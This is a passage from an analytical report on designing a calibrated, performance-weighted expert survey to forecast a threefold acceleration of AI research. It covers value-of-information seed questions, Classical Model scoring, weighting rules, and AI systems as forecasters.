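Suppose expert C, who gives the threefold acceleration a 25% chance, considers two possible events. C gives the first a 40% chance, and would raise the forecast to 40% if it happened and lower it to 15% if it did not. The forecast would therefore move by 15 points with a probability of 40% and by 10 points with a probability of 60%, or 12 points on average. C gives the second event only a 2% chance, and would raise the forecast to 90% if it happened and lower it to about 23.7% if it did not. The average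 movement is only 2.6 points, so the first event makes the better question, even though the second could change the forecast more. McCaslin and colleagues used a different formula based on the same principle.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). But the best question in the study had only about 6% of the maximum possible value, and the best from the platforms had 0.3%. Only eight people gave the ratings, and they had to make difficult judgements very quickly.

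An interviewer could ask what evidence by mid-2027 would most change someone's forecast of a threefold acceleration. METR's pilot did part of this with its milestones. The superforecasters' answers suggest that a question about month-long research projects would be much more useful than one about RE-Bench.

The organiser should keep seed questions that have a high value of information and on which people disagree. If everyone gives the same forecast for an event, its outcome can't show who forecasts better, however much it would teach them all about the target. The trees would also be useful after the questions resolve. If C said that an event would raise their forecast to 40%, but still says 25% after it happens, the organiser can ask why, and C should have to explain, even if there is a good reason.

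The main drawback is the work involved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. Ten interviews could then produce most of the 15 to 20 questions a survey needs.

### Five sample seed questions

These questions assume that the survey opens in January 2027 and that all the answers are available by the end of June. For each question, experts would give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

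| Seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| What is the longest 80% time horizon, in hours, that METR will have reported for any AI model by June 30, 2027? | METR's published estimates |
| On June 30, 2027, what will the record time in the NanoGPT speedrun be, as a percentage of the record on January 1? | The contest's public record |
| Of 200 code changes that a new AI model writes and that pass automatic tests, what percentage will the projects' maintainers accept? | A study that the organiser commissions |
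| In a finished but unpublished randomised trial, by what percentage did a newer AI model change the time researchers needed for a set task? | The trial's authors |
| If an AI agent gets four times as much computing power for the same research task, by what percentage will its median improvement over the starting code rise? | An experiment that the organiser runs and keeps secret |

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. It measures progress in algorithms, which is part of effective compute. METR's *Notes* include an analysis of how much humans and AI agents have each contributed to the contest. The third question builds on another METR note, from March 2026, which found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests.

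The more agents gain from extra computing power in the last question, the stronger the case that a shortage of it would prevent an intelligence explosion. A small experiment wouldn't settle this for a company the size of Anthropic, but people who have thought carefully about the problem should forecast the experiment's result better than people who haven't.

The five questions depend on different things, so one strong model is less likely to change all the answers at once. It could still change both of the first two, by lengthening the time horizon and shortening the record time. For the other 10 to 15, the organiser should look for questions that a new model would hardly affect, such as how much computing power the laboratories will have.

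Surveys of how much AI helps people would make a weak sixth question, because the answer would be an opinion that depends heavily on the question's wording. METR's median respondent said that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR hopes to survey the same people again, so the forecast could eventually be scored. But the same respondents reported a median gain of 3 times when METR asked about speed, compared with 1.4 to 2 times when it asked about value in three different ways.

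Before the survey opens, one or two specialists who will not be on the panel should try all the questions. Hanea and Nane strongly encourage this dry run because it exposes ambiguous wording. They also suggest that organisers can mix the seed and target questions in random order, so that tiredness does not affect only the questions at the end.

### Scoring and publishing the answers

The organiser would score the seed answers with the Classical Model and use the scores to weight the experts' forecasts of the targets. If nearly everyone is badly calibrated, Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights, because the Classical Model could otherwise give all the weight to one expert who is also badly calibrated, but less so than the others.

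The organiser would then publish three combined forecasts side by side, one weighted by reputation, one with equal weights and one weighted by performance. The reputation weights could come from citations, using a formula fixed in advance. Readers could see how much the forecast depends on the weighting rule, and if all three forecasts are similar, they need not worry about which rule is best.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a close precedent. It shows political scientists' median forecasts next to a version that corrects for their pessimism, along with forecasts from Metaculus and several AI systems. The correction applies to the experts as a group and does not weight them individually, but the layout lets readers compare the methods.

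As more questions resolve, the organiser would recalculate the weights by a rule announced at the start. Twenty seed questions in January and ten more each quarter would give 50 by October. The experts should also update their target forecasts each quarter. Regular participation seems feasible, since 65 of the 77 forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues returned for a second survey three months later.

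If AI takes over AI research in 2027, weights that first appear in July may be too late. An organiser worried about this can ask fewer questions about future events and more about unpublished results, whose answers are available as soon as the survey closes.

### What the invented panel would forecast

The three invented experts, A, B and C, gave the threefold acceleration a 10%, 60% and 25% chance, respectively. B was famous but badly overconfident on the seed questions, so B received no weight. The table shows the combined forecasts, and what they would have been if A and B had swapped only their forecasts of the acceleration.

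| Rule | Original forecasts | A and B swap forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation weights | 43% | 23% |
| Equal weights | 32% | 32% |
| Performance weights | 15% | 49% |
| Half equal, half performance | 23% | 40% |

Performance weighting gives the lowest forecast in the first case and the highest in the second. It gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions, whether they are sceptics or believers, so the choice of those questions needs great care.

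The mixture in the last row averages the equal and performance-weighted forecasts. It gives A about half the weight, C a third and B a sixth. B's poor record lowers B's weight, but B keeps some influence in case the seed questions were a bad test. The mixture is also more stable, since one different answer from C would have raised the performance-weighted forecast from 15% to 18% but moved the mixture by only half as much.

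The two experts from the case for equal weights, whose average squared errors were 1 and 2, show why a mixture can be worthwhile. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.75 with equal weights, and 0.83 when an organiser wrongly put 90% of the weight on the better expert. Averaging these two sets of weights puts 70% on the better expert and reduces the error to 0.67, almost exactly the lowest possible. If the organiser had already found the best weights, mixing them with equal weights would have raised the error only from 0.67 to 0.69.

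A half-and-half mixture is a reasonable starting point for a first survey with few seed questions, though no evidence shows that it is the best mixture for forecasts of AI. The performance share could rise if the weights keep doing well on new questions.

### Formulas and AI systems as panel members

The organiser should also score a simple formula that extends recent trends, since the median forecast in the existential risk tournament failed to beat one. The organiser can produce the formula's percentiles by applying it to past six-month periods and measuring how far it missed. Experts who do worse than the formula on most seed questions add little to it.

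But the formula should get no weight in the target forecast. Suppose it scores as well as A on the seed questions and gives the threefold acceleration a 2% chance because it extrapolates the old pace. Including it would cut the panel's performance-weighted forecast from 15% to about 10%. Its score would be no evidence against an acceleration, because it would give the same low forecast whether or not one was coming.

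AI forecasters are more useful because they can consider arguments as well as trends. The best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions, and they are far cheaper. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. An organiser can also give an AI system hundreds of seed questions, which would tire a person, and so measure its calibration much more precisely. For weighting, the organiser should use only the questions that the human experts also answered, because the Classical Model's scores depend on the number of questions.

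It is less clear how well these systems forecast events with no precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard where a group of leading language models estimates the risk of AI catastrophes. As with human forecasters, good scores on ordinary questions may not carry over to these estimates. The models also learn from much of the same text, and some come from companies with a financial interest in the answer. An organiser could combine all the AI systems into one panel member and publish the result with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to expand ForecastBench in the autumn of 2026 with questions that require percentiles, which would show how well AI systems handle the format this survey needs.

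### Short skill tests

Some experts will not have time for 20 seed questions, but a ten-minute test of reasoning or general knowledge shouldn't determine anyone's weight, because there seems to be no published evidence that such tests can rank AI specialists. The best forecasters in the IARPA tournament did better on reasoning tests, but in DellaVigna and Pope's study, selecting people mainly on one good question produced a better group of students but not a better group of academics. A short test may still show that somebody does not understand percentiles, and the organiser can then offer training before the survey begins.

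### Whether skill on seed questions carries over

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI or an intelligence explosion, so it is fair to question how much a calibration score from other questions is worth. But the alternatives have the same problem. Weighting by reputation assumes that famous or highly cited experts forecast these events more accurately, for which there is less evidence. Equal weighting avoids choosing between experts, but it gives full weight to people whose 90% ranges miss the truth more than half the time. Overconfidence is common among specialists in every field that Cooke and others have tested, and it would be surprising if it disappeared when the same people forecast recursive self-improvement.

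The weakest part of the design is still the assumption that skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. In the existential risk tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relationship with long-run beliefs, and in Parry and colleagues' study it had only a slight one. An organiser therefore cannot expect performance weights to reveal a hidden consensus among the best forecasters, although these findings do not show that accurate people are worse at long-run questions.

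The survey could test part of the assumption. The organiser could set the weights using only benchmark questions and test them on questions about randomised trials, then do the reverse, instead of holding back seed questions at random. This would be a hard test, because experts have tended to make opposite errors on the two kinds of question. If the weights still beat equal weights, the organiser would have more reason to trust them on a target that resembles neither kind. If they don't, the organiser should rely mainly on equal weights.

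The organiser can also check whether people who did well on three-month questions do well on one-year questions, and whether the relationship weakens as the forecasts reach further ahead. Even a strong relationship at one year would be little evidence that these people could forecast a sudden break in the trend.

Noise is easier to deal with. Twenty questions are enough to identify someone like B, but not to rank A above C reliably. The organiser can therefore use the first round mainly to reduce the weight of very overconfident experts, and wait to make finer distinctions until more questions have resolved.

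### Insiders, eminent researchers and rapid change

Laboratory staff may have both inside knowledge and a financial interest, and their scores on the seed questions can help show which matters more. The scores should be higher if inside knowledge makes staff more accurate and lower if wishful thinking distorts their judgement.

Scoring cannot prevent experts from deliberately slanting their forecasts, however. The Classical Model protects against dishonesty only on questions that get scored, so an employee could answer every seed question honestly, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate or play down the target forecast, knowing that nobody can check it for years. Hanea and Nane mention that organisers sometimes ask experts to disclose conflicts of interest on a consent form, which would help. The organiser should also publish the combined forecast with and without laboratory staff.

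The choice of insiders also matters. METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its survey, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged those gains in the 2025 trial. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more accurately than staff who report on their own work. A survey with 15 places for laboratory staff could reserve several for such people.

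Eminent researchers have more to lose from a public score than doctoral students do, and some will refuse to take part. The organiser could reassure them by publishing scores under numbers instead of names, as the ice-sheet panel did. Its readers could see that twelve experts had received no weight, but not which twelve. Researchers who still refuse to be scored can give a forecast without answering the seed questions, which would count in the equal-weighted and reputation-weighted forecasts but not in the performance-weighted one. If most eminent researchers choose this option, the organiser should say so prominently, because the performance-weighted forecast would then leave out many of the people readers most want to hear from.

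AI also changes so quickly that an expert's record can become outdated. The tools that slowed METR's programmers down in early 2025 had much better successors within months, and someone who understood the old tools well may not have kept up. Giving more weight to recent questions would help, but it leaves fewer questions to judge people by. If the organiser counts only the last six months, an expert may have just 20 scored answers at any time, which is too few to distinguish A from C. The organiser could calculate the weights both ways and treat any large difference as a sign that the experts' relative skill is changing, or that the scores are still mostly noise.
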